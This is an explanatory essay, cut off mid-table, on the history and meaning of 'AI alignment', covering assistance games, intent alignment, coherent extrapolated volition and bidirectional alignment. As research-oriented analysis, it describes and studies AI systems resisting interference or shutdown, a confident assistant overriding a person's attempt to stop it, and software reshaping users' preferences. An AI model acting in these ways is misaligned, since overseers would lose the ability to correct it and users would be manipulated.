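# Is "alignment" the right word for fitting AI minds and human minds together?

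## What "alignment" means and what the objection to it says

AI alignment is the usual name for the problem of making AI systems act as people want. The name also covers a research field, a family of training methods that AI companies use on their chatbots, and a worry that far more capable systems might pursue aims nobody meant to give them. Most definitions describe an AI system and something it ought to fit, such as a user's instructions or the values of humanity. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, a large association of AI researchers, invited papers on ensuring that the "goals and actions of such systems are aligned with human values". Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces the call.

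Critics object that human values do not stay fixed while a machine is brought into line with them. People disagree with each other and change their minds, sometimes because of the machines themselves. These critics see the task as coordinating two kinds of mind that change each other, and they think "alignment" is the wrong word for it. Whether they are right depends partly on what the word means, and its history is more complicated than its present use suggests. Here, an AI system's "target" means whatever the system ought to fit, whether that is instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values.

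### From Wiener's warning to "Friendly AI"

Histories of the problem usually start with a lecture that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in Chicago in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in. Checkers programs of the day already learned from the record of their games, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener worried even more about speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may learn what is wrong only when it is too late to switch it off. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that people who use such machines need to make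 certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want and not just an imitation of it.

Writers on alignment constantly quote that sentence but rarely the two before it, where Wiener expected disaster "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other" join in pursuit of a common purpose, and blamed incomplete communication between them. He called their work co-operation and, a little further on, a joint enterprise. So both pictures in the present dispute appear within a few lines of each other. In one, people put a purpose into a machine, and in the other, two unlike parties try to work together. Wiener can't easily be counted among the critics, since he never proposed that people should revise their purposes to suit the machine. But he doubted that obedience could be the whole answer. He wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go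 together in slaves, and he expected the same trouble from machines.

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good added the idea of a machine that improves itself until it surpasses human intelligence. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes Good as saying that such a machine would "transform society in an unimaginable way". By 2001 the problem of making such a mind safe was called "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI, and capitalized "Friendly" to mark it as a technical term. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, which came to call its subject "Friendly AI".

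One reader of Language Log recalled that the label "friendly" confused people because Yudkowsky's meaning was some way from the plain one. Others spoke of the "control problem", but MIRI's researchers disliked that too. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "AI control" sounds to them like making an AI that wants bad things and then forcing it to do good ones.

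### Who named it?

The institute changed its vocabulary in the autumn of 2014, and the accounts of how this came about conflict.

On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on "corrigibility", meaning an AI system's readiness to cooperate when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It still called this a problem in Friendly AI research. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, drafts of the institute's research agenda also used "Friendly AI" as late as 23 October, but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Looser phrases about a system aligned with its programmers' intentions had appeared earlier.

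In the same weeks, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, warned in his essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a machine's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) might not be aligned with the values of the human race. He called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and referred to the value alignment problem by name. The essay is usually dated 14 November, but that may be the date of the online conversation he was replying to, and a reader at the time complained that his reply had appeared much later than the others. The published dates therefore cannot show whether Russell or MIRI's drafters used the term first.

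Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI earlier in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Yudkowsky has also credited Russell with "value alignment problem". But when the host of a later event asked Russell whether he had coined the name, Russell reportedly said he had not.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, on the page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the 2014 corrigibility paper introduced the term "AI alignment problem". The published text does not support this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses "aligned" only in passing, as in the wish for a system "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations", and never uses the phrase "alignment problem". The draft of October 2014 may have differed, though the announcement published with it suggests that it did not. A better candidate among MIRI's own papers is the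 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which dates from the end of 2014 and has the word in its title. It defines an aligned system, as quoted in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

Some of these accounts may be compatible. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had written about "value alignment" between users and software agents in 2002, so Russell could have passed on the phrase without regarding it as his own, though this is a guess. It is clearer how the word spread. Paul Christiano, an influential researcher who had blogged under the heading "AI control", switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI, and in 2018 a widely read newsletter and an online research forum also took the name. The word was already becoming more common in scholarly writing. In a rough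 count by Language Log, scholarly search results for "alignment" rose about 64-fold between the early 1970s and the early 2010s, while those for the everyday word "results", included as a check, rose less than fourfold.

Who first used the word matters less here than how much its early uses varied in what a machine should be aligned with. In the corrigibility paper, the target was the programmers' motivations. In Russell's essay it was the values of the human race, which he described in the same sentence as very difficult to pin down, and in MIRI's agenda it was human interests. All three appeared within about four months, and in each case it was the machine that had to fit the target.

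### The word already had two senses

Outside AI, "alignment" does not always imply that direction. When readers of Language Log discussed the word, one thought of garages and wheels. Another remembered raising a concern with a manager, who replied "I am totally aligned with you". A mechanic who aligns a wheel moves the wheel and leaves the car's frame where it is. The manager was claiming that the two of them agreed, without saying who had changed their mind.

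The sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt separated these senses in a 1976 paper called *Aligning actions*, which Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* quotes at length. They studied the small verbal repairs that keep social life going, such as apologies, excuses and disclaimers, and found that these do two things. They help people fit their individual acts "one to another", so that they can carry on doing something together. They also help people deal with the gap between somebody's conduct and what the culture expects. A latecomer's apology to a meeting does both, because it lets the meeting resume and concedes that one ought to arrive on time.

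The linguist who wrote the post judged that fitting conduct to a standard is "exactly what is now meant by alignment" in AI. That seems right, given the definitions above. He also looked for evidence that Yudkowsky had taken the word from sociology and found none, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

Psychologists of language went the other way. In 2004 Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that conversation works because the speakers' mental representations grow alike at several levels, from the choice of words and grammar up to the picture each has of the situation under discussion. Somebody who normally says "couch" starts saying "sofa" after hearing it from a friend, while the friend picks up something else in return. Here alignment is mutual by definition, and neither speaker is the standard for the other. (Experiments on whether people and chatbots do the same come later.)

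Bensinger, who was close to the naming of AI alignment, pointed out the two-way reading in 2020 when he explained why MIRI had preferred "alignment" to Russell's "value alignment". MIRI did not want people to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn values, for the whole. Bensinger added his own complaint that "value alignment" could suggest that humans and AI systems both have values and that the job is to bring their values together. He found this confusing because values are associated more with humans in everyday speech, and because Yudkowsky had reserved the word "values" for what humanity truly prefers.

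Bensinger saw the two-way reading and avoided it, but his reasons were about vocabulary. He did not argue that mutual adjustment would be a bad aim, and his remark is not evidence that anyone at MIRI considered and rejected that aim in 2014.

### What developers train present systems towards

The one-way picture describes current training fairly well. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had little training beyond this and did not reliably follow instructions. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of translating "apple" into French. A user would type a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then add "apple" and leave its translation blank. GPT-3 would fill in "pomme". The model could already translate, but the user had to write the request as text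 for it to continue. Further training turned such models into products that people could talk to.

One common method uses human feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

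Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In another method, the developers write down a set of principles, and a model uses them to criticise, revise or rank answers, which replaces much of the raters' work. Under both methods, training changes the language model but not the target, meaning the raters or the written principles. Developers do revise their principles between one model and the next.

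In a 2020 paper on values and alignment, the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six possible answers to what AI should be aligned with, which people tend to confuse. The differences show up when, for example, a smoker tells an AI assistant, "Order my usual cigarettes."

| Gabriel's target | What an aligned assistant would go by |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The words of the order, even if the usual shop has just tripled its price |
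| Expressed intentions | What the smoker meant by the words: the same brand, at something like the normal price |
| Revealed preferences | What past behaviour shows, so it might place the order without waiting for the request |
| Informed preferences | What the smoker would want if rational and well informed, perhaps nicotine patches |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the smoker, whether or not the smoker would ever agree |
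| Values | What is morally right, as the person or the society sees it, which may bring in whoever else breathes the smoke |

Near the top of this table, the complaint about a fixed target is weak. An order is fixed once it is given, so an assistant can get it right or wrong. As *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out, nobody expects a translation app to do more than translate when asked. Near the bottom, somebody has to choose the target before anyone can check whether the assistant has hit it, and different people will choose different targets.

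### The objection, step by step

Critics state the objection in various ways. Laid out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. To align one thing with another is to move the first until it fits, while the other stays put.
2. "AI alignment" therefore assumes a target that stays put, and in the ambitious versions that target is human values.
3. Human values do not stay put. They differ between people and shift over time. AI systems influence them, and people adapt to AI systems as well as the reverse.
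4. Researchers who assume otherwise will build the wrong thing, such as a system that serves one group's values as they stood in one year, or one that holds people to the values it was trained on.
5. So the task is better described as coordination between people and AI systems than as the alignment of one with the other.

Step 1 fails as a claim about English. Pickering and Garrod's speakers align with each other, and both adjust. Even one-way alignment can have a moving target, as when an astronomer turns a telescope all night to keep it aligned with a star. Step 1 is more plausible as a claim about what most AI researchers have in mind, but the argument does not really need it. If steps 3 and 4 are true, the research has a problem whatever it is called, and if researchers already allow for everything in step 3, a one-sided word may do no harm.

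The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3, where "stay put" covers four different assumptions. It can mean that the target is single, constant, independent or one-sided, and evidence against one of these is often not evidence against the others.

Critics object most often to the assumption that one target can suit everyone, which is also the assumption alignment researchers most readily disown. Asked about it in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field "thinks there's a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into the machine. In his 2019 book he had already called this the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. The AAAI call also includes the question of how to model "a diverse set of human preferences". But training can build in the assumption of a single target even if nobody believes it. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer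 a blunt answer and 30 percent a gentle one. By the formula above, the blunt answer scores about 0.85 higher, so training pushes the model towards bluntness with everybody unless the developers give it some way to take account of who is asking.

A target is constant if it stays the same over time. If a parent measures a child's feet in June and buys school shoes in that size, the shoes will pinch in September, even though nobody made a mistake in June. The star in the telescope is not constant either, but it shows that a changing target need not prevent alignment, as long as something keeps measuring it.

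Independence means that the AI does not alter the target. The telescope has no effect on the star, but a music service can change its listeners' taste. It plays what they like, and after a year they like what it has been playing. The service may then score very well at matching their taste, but it is hard to say how much of that is success. Independence can fail even when a survey finds steady preferences. If the service plays someone the songs of their twenties for decades, it may keep their taste from changing as it otherwise would have.

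One-sidedness concerns who has to adjust. When a driver moves a car seat to fit, only the seat changes, but two people carrying a sofa downstairs each have to keep changing grip and pace to suit the other. Some GPT-3 users adjusted to the model by learning to phrase requests as unfinished lists, and training models to follow instructions moved much of that burden onto the machine. Most users would call that progress. Critics therefore have to argue that some adjustment on the human side is either unavoidable or worth having.

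One-sidedness also differs from the rest because it is partly a demand. Someone can accept that human values are many and changing, and that AI influences them, and still insist that the AI should be the one to adapt. So a critic who has shown that values vary and change still needs a further argument that people should adapt to AI too.

Three positions differ on these assumptions. The first is matching, the aim of making an AI system's goals or behaviour fit what people want or value. Russell holds a version of it in his work on assistance games, where a machine has to learn what a person wants. Christiano's intent alignment is another version, and requires only that an AI try to do what its operator wants. Defenders of matching can fairly easily give up the assumption that the target is single or constant, but they still assume that the AI adapts to people.

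The critics' alternative, coordination, aims to get parties to act in ways that fit together, whether or not they want the same things. In one form, mutual adjustment, people and AI systems both change in response to each other. In the other, agreed terms, parties whose values differ, and may go on differing, keep to rules that each has reason to accept. Suppose a pianist practises late and a next-door neighbour goes to bed early. Matching their values would mean getting the pianist to care about the neighbour's sleep as much as the neighbour does. Under mutual adjustment, the pianist gradually starts playing earlier and the neighbour starts going to bed later, perhaps without either of them deciding to. Under agreed terms, the pianist doesn't play after ten, and the neighbour doesn't have to like the piano for the arrangement to work.

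## The case for matching AI to what people value

Defenders of matching think AI should adapt to people, because people build AI systems for their own purposes and live with the results when the systems go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people may pursue their own objectives, but machines "are not entitled to pursue their own objectives". An employer has to bargain with an employee because the employee has a life outside the job. Russell argues that a robot "has no interests of its own" and that people are building it for their own benefit, so there is no one to bargain with.

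People may also be unable to correct a powerful system that wants something else. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, starts from the observation that intelligence gives humans power over other species. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, they have to keep power over something stronger than they are, and keep it for good. A capable machine with the wrong objective would have reason to protect that objective in advance, for instance by gathering resources and resisting interference. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a system "working at cross purposes to humanity", which wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If the machine wants people to get what they want, its greater strength is much less of a threat. (Whether a bargain could hold between such unequal parties comes later.)

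Probably the best argument for adapting only the AI is that changing people can be easier than serving them. If success just means that people and machines fit each other, changing the people counts as much as changing the machine. Russell's example is the software that picks posts on social media. Its makers set it to maximise clicks, and it can get more of them by showing people what they like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell holds that such software learns to change people, and that this may contribute to polarisation. Under a rule that only the machine may adapt, that outcome at least counts as a failure.

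The argument from entitlement is weaker than the other two because it depends on the premise that machines have no interests. Someone who came to believe that an AI system could suffer would have to reconsider it. The other two arguments would still apply, because a machine with interests could still be impossible to correct, and changing people could still be easier for it than serving them.

None of this requires human values to be fixed. Russell's main complaint about AI research is that it relies on fixed objectives. In what he calls the standard model, designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this can't work outside laboratories and board games, because people cannot state what they want completely and correctly. Russell objects to fixing the machine's objective, while the critics of "alignment" worry about assuming that what people want is fixed too.

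### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Russell's proposal. It builds on a technique in which a machine works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching their behaviour. A robot that watches a woman every morning could learn this way that she wants coffee. It should then want her to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. Watching is also a poor way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't stop to point out where she keeps the spare beans.

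So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game for two players, which researchers now call an assistance game. At the start the person sees $\theta$, a set of numbers that determines how much each outcome is worth to her. The robot does not see $\theta$, though both players know how likely each possible $\theta$ was beforehand. In every round, both look at the state of the world $s$ and choose actions, $a^H$ for the human and $a^R$ for the robot. Both then get the same reward,

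$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

and the robot revises its estimate of $\theta$ in the light of what she did.

The robot and the person share the same reward, so the robot cannot gain at her expense. It also has a reason to learn what she values, because $\theta$ is hidden from it. Nobody has to program the robot to ask questions or tell the person to teach it, because both raise the shared reward.

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant to tidy a shared folder. The assistant estimates a 60 percent chance that she wants the old drafts deleted and a 40 percent chance that she wants them kept. A right guess is worth 10 to her and a wrong one −10. Asking her first subtracts 1 for the interruption, and she will answer truthfully.

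$$\text{Act on the guess: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$\text{Ask first: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

An assistant certain of its instructions would never ask, since the answer could not change what it does. This one is uncertain, so it should ask even if nobody has told it to. Suppose it has confidence $p$ in its best guess and asking a question reduces the payoff by $c$. Acting is then worth $20p - 10$ and asking is worth $10 - c$, so asking is better whenever $p < 1 - c/20$. If $c = 1$, the assistant should keep asking until it is 95 percent sure.

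The same arithmetic applies to whether a machine would let people switch it off. Suppose the assistant can't ask, but can announce that it is about to delete the drafts and give her time to stop it. If she stops it exactly when it is wrong, announcing first has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, more than the 2 from going ahead regardless. Russell cites a general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never loses, by its own estimate, from letting the person switch it off.

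That result depends on assumptions about the person, though. Say she makes the wrong call a quarter of the time. At 60 percent confidence, waiting for her is still worth 3.5, more than the 2 from acting. At 95 percent confidence, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 9, so the assistant expects to do better by ignoring her. This is fine if its confidence is well founded, but an assistant with a mistaken picture of how people behave may be very confident and wrong. Russell gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess and, taking every move as deliberate, concludes that the player wanted to lose.

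### The game already involves coordination

Critics who want coordination in place of alignment may be surprised by how much coordination this model contains. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this at face value learns that she prefers staples, but not how slight the preference is. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can take this to mean that she likes the two about equally, and make 50 of each. The total is then 51.00, an increase of more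 than 4.

In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. This works only if the robot reads the signal as she intends it. The signal is a convention, a shared way of acting that works because each party expects the other to follow it. Russell lists such conventions among the things the model produces. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later solved larger games about cooking. It found the same pattern, with the person teaching and the robot interpreting, and called value alignment "necessarily cooperative".

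So the person adjusts too, but only in what she does. She makes a paperclip she would not otherwise have made, and her liking for paperclips stays at 0.49. Critics who say that assistance games leave out mutual adjustment must mean adjustment of wants, or the way conventions come about. The critics have a point about conventions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the best the person and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before she learns $\theta$. They say that nobody can program a human to follow such a plan, and they leave to future research how two independent parties arrive at matching strategies.

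The person's wants, however, can't change during the game, because its definition calls $\theta$ "static". Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an efficient solution might therefore have the person send $\theta$ to the robot once, after which both maximise a known reward. In practice nobody can put everything they want into a message, so the robot still has to learn about $\theta$. But if $\theta$ could change, even a perfect message would go out of date.

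In the folder example, an assistant that reaches 99 percent confidence stops asking, and if it believes that wants never change, it has no reason to start again. If it instead allows a 10 percent chance each year that she has switched to the other option, its confidence falls to about 89 percent after a year, below the 95 percent threshold, and it asks again. This kind of change is easy enough to add to the model, but it is much harder to say what the assistant should aim at when its own actions cause the change.

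### Putting the model to work

For years assistance games were a theory with toy examples, in which the person typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the idea works in a larger setting. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house and the assistant doesn't know which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the person has. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

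A standard learning algorithm failed because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might score better by keeping the person from building. The shared reward is meant to remove that incentive. Their successful method separates prediction from planning, which the first algorithm had to learn at the same time. One part of the network predicts the goal and the person's next moves, and a search procedure borrowed from programs that play chess and Go uses those predictions to plan.

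With a simulated builder, the assistance-game assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the builder's actions from around 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, which is closer to the first stage of chatbot training, built about 3 percent. Real players then built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers, and rated each helper out of five. The imitation-trained assistant got 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Players especially liked how the assistance-game assistant responded to correction. When it had built the walls too high and someone knocked off a block, it removed the other extra blocks.

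Chatbots are a harder case because requests in ordinary language can mean so many things. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the assistance game to them. In its system, a language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. The calculation is the same as in the folder example, except that a language model supplies the numbers.

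On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the system satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The system also learned when not to ask. Acting first is often better if the user can easily fix a mistake. In the folder example, suppose the drafts go to a recycling bin, so a wrong guess only reduces the value to her from 10 to 8. Acting is then worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 8 = 9.2$, slightly more than the 9 from asking.

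Ordinary reasoning models did not do this on their own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models asked fewer questions when set to reason harder. The extra reasoning did not make them less sure of what the user wanted, and they apparently used it to write a better answer to the interpretation they had already adopted.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested only with simulated users, but M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) also tested with real ones. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, they trained an assistant to ask questions about an image before generating it. They removed details from full descriptions and rewarded the assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In 456 sessions, 76 people used the assistant to try to get a picture that matched a reference image. Their pictures matched better than those made with the untrained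 assistant, and took fewer questions and less time.

These results are good evidence that machines can find out what someone wants by treating it as unknown. But in every experiment, the goal existed before the conversation began. The players had a house to copy, the image-makers had a reference picture, and the simulated cooks had a list. People who ask for "a picture of a family having breakfast" often have no picture in mind, and asking them whether the table should be oak may give them a preference they didn't have before. The experiments can't show whether an assistant in that situation would be discovering what people want or helping to form it.

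Russell acknowledges the gap. He calls the plasticity of human preferences a very important issue and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average. He also worries that a machine may gradually mould preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". The 2016 paper ends more confidently, with the hope "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all" but to build machines that come to the right one over time. This approach removes the fixed objective from the machine but still assumes that there is a right purpose for it to find.

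### Intent alignment

An assistance game also assumes that the machine is pursuing the person's reward. A system that learns its behaviour through training may not be, and Christiano's version of matching focuses on this possible failure. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines alignment between an AI, A, and its operator, H, in a single line: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

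Christiano uses the word "trying" because he means the definition to cover an assistant's motives and not its knowledge or skill. An aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or be wrong about morality. Better information would make it more useful without making it more aligned.

Christiano gives the example of an AI that buys apples for its operator because it believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. He calls the AI aligned because it was trying to get her what she wants and merely had the facts wrong. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "the AI wants what she wants". Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading, in which the AI wants whatever fits the description "what she wants". In the *de re* reading, she wants some particular thing, such as oranges, and the AI wants that thing too.

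The difference matters most when she changes her mind. Suppose a second AI wants her to have oranges whether or not she wants them. In February it buys the right fruit and Christiano's AI doesn't, so it would score higher on a test that only counted correct deliveries, even though it is the worse choice. In March she stops wanting oranges. Christiano's AI buys something else once it finds out, but the second AI keeps buying oranges and has a reason to stop her if she tries to cancel the order.

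So a *de dicto* target can change over time, as its defenders intend, just as mail addressed to "the occupant" still reaches the right person after the house changes hands. The target also differs between operators, since each has her own wants, and it covers only part of what she cares about. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who may care a great deal that their parents are well looked after without intending their staff to do it. An AI that pursued all of its operator's goals, whether or not it was asked to, could be a nuisance or worse.

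Christiano also expects an aligned AI to decide when to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The folder example uses the same quantities, so an assistance game can serve as a simplified model of intent alignment, one that assumes the AI is trying to help.

Christiano points out two problems with the definition. First, it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, so we can't simply infer a system's motive from the goal of its training. Second, he calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". It could mean anything on Gabriel's list, from the words of the cigarette order to the smoker's long-term health. Christiano counts working out what the phrase should mean as part of the alignment problem,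 but not the larger task of understanding what people want and settling philosophical questions.

This narrowness is deliberate, since he regards the excluded problems as less urgent and likely to need different methods. But it leaves out much of what the critics care about. The late-night pianist and the neighbour could each have an assistant perfectly aligned with them and still disagree about practice after ten. Something besides intent alignment has to settle that dispute, perhaps a fair procedure for choosing rules.

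The definition also doesn't fully protect the operator from her own assistant. An aligned AI won't try to manipulate her if she doesn't want it to, but it may still change her while sincerely helping. After years of it giving her new options, summarising the news and answering her questions about right and wrong, she may want different things, which the AI will then faithfully pursue. It would have been aligned throughout by Christiano's test, which doesn't measure whether she is better off.

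### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's older proposal is far more ambitious, since it covers everyone at once and includes how they might grow. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done as Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

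In the diamond example, Fred's request is close to his volition, and he would agree at once if somebody told him. Yudkowsky then extended the idea to all of humanity. The target for a superintelligent machine would be what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. This resembles the informed preferences in Gabriel's list, but it covers the whole species and includes moral growth. A machine would have to estimate it from detailed models of human minds. Nobody knows how to do that, and Yudkowsky offered no method. He thought choosing the target was only moderately hard compared with building a machine that could keep to any target without wiping people out.

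He described three ways extrapolation can go badly. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, because small accidents could send a person's wishes in different directions. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if given one but would complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should make the machine more cautious, and it should be more cautious about steering people towards something than about warning them off it. It also wouldn't simply count votes, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

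One objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may not converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Extra facts alone wouldn't give the hunter the scientist's wish, because it depends on a culture and education the hunter never had, and a different education would have produced different wishes. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that Fred's possible future selves would probably each design a different AI. If the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting, there may be no single answer to what they *would* want.

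Yudkowsky replies that the machine should act only where people's wishes agree. Where the future course of humanity is open, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If human wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". He accepts that enough spread would make the proposal unworkable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scheme would force a false agreement on everyone, but it doesn't show that people would agree on much. They might converge on very little beyond avoiding disaster, in which case the machine could help with emergencies but not with most of what people argue about.

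They could also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 percent of humanity, suitably extrapolated, turn out to be selfish and vote to strip the other 20 percent of their say. He calls this "a real possibility" but won't rule it out with a bill of rights, because he thinks programmers who write in their own favourite rights are taking over the world. He would allow at most an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who could reject the outcome but not steer it. A critic can answer that leaving rights out is as much a choice as putting them in, and Yudkowsky more or less grants this when he writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

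Whatever its faults, Yudkowsky's proposal was designed around the fact that human values change. He supposes that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, sometimes by changes that people now regard as moral progress. Principles that today's programmers wrote into a machine might look as bad in two centuries as some principles of 1800 look now. So he wanted the rules to change whenever they horrify people, or in advance if they would predictably horrify people later.

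### Checking the proposals against the four senses of "fixed"

Set against the four senses of "fixed", the proposals come out quite differently.

| | Single | Constant | Independent of the AI | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game, basic version | The model has only one person in it | Yes, by definition | Yes, by assumption | Yes for wants, though the person adapts how she acts |
| Intent alignment | No, each operator has her own | No, it follows her changes of mind | Not guaranteed | Yes |
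| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yes, but only where wishes agree | No, it allows for moral growth | An open problem for its author | Yes |

The criticism that alignment researchers assume one constant set of values for everybody therefore does not apply to most of what is in these three proposals. It applies best to the basic assistance game, where the constant $\theta$ is a simplification that its inventors could relax. Researchers have since built versions with several people, and with people who don't know their own preferences. Russell still lists how to weigh one person's interests against another's as an unsolved problem.

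Alignment is deliberately one-sided, in that AI is meant to fit people and not the reverse. Russell defends this outright. Christiano's definition includes it, since the AI tries to do what its operator wants. Yudkowsky wants humankind to stay "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" and gives no weight to any wishes of the machine. To dispute this one-sidedness, critics would have to show that people ought to change what they want to suit machines, or that they can't help doing so.

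Matching is weakest on the second of these, because none of the three can fully handle a target that the AI itself alters. In the basic assistance game, the problem cannot come up because neither player's actions affect $\theta$. Once actions can affect it, the shared reward no longer determines what the robot should do, because somebody has to decide whether to score the result by the old $\theta$ or the new one. An AI with the right intentions can change what its operator wants without meaning to.

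Yudkowsky came closest to addressing this. He did not want the machine to argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he feared they would consult it instead of working out their own philosophies. He wrote that they needed something that would "shut up and help". But a machine that shapes the future also shapes the people whose later wishes it predicts, so its predictions have to account for its own effects on them. Yudkowsky saw that this could lead to an infinite regress and wrote that he was still thinking about how to prevent it.

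## The case for people and AI adjusting to each other

Matching AI to people works least well when the AI changes those people. Some researchers therefore see alignment as a never-ending process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. The mildest proposal is that people learn to use AI well. Bolder proposals are that people revise their values alongside machines, or think about what they owe to machines.

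### What researchers had been studying

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the mild version in *Position*, a paper for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They complain that researchers use "alignment" without a shared definition, and they want one that covers influence in both directions. Their framework, bidirectional human-AI alignment, includes both aligning AI with humans, which is the familiar work of specifying human values and training systems to respect them, and aligning humans with AI.

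To see how much work existed on each half, the team reviewed papers from January 2019 to January 2024. They started with 34,213, mostly from leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, and narrowed these to 2,136 by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "human", "alignment" and "trust". They then kept the 411 that could help answer one of six questions, such as how developers turn values into something a model can learn, or how studies help people understand and evaluate AI.

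The project's leader read all 411 papers, and 12 colleagues divided them up for a second reading. The team built a set of categories from their notes, and two people then marked which categories applied to each paper. They agreed 78 percent of the time, which is respectable, though two people will agree fairly often by chance when most categories don't apply to most papers.

| Topic | What the papers mostly did | What few of them did |
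|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people value | Asked people directly, for example through ratings and rankings | Inferred values from behaviour, or simulated people's feedback |
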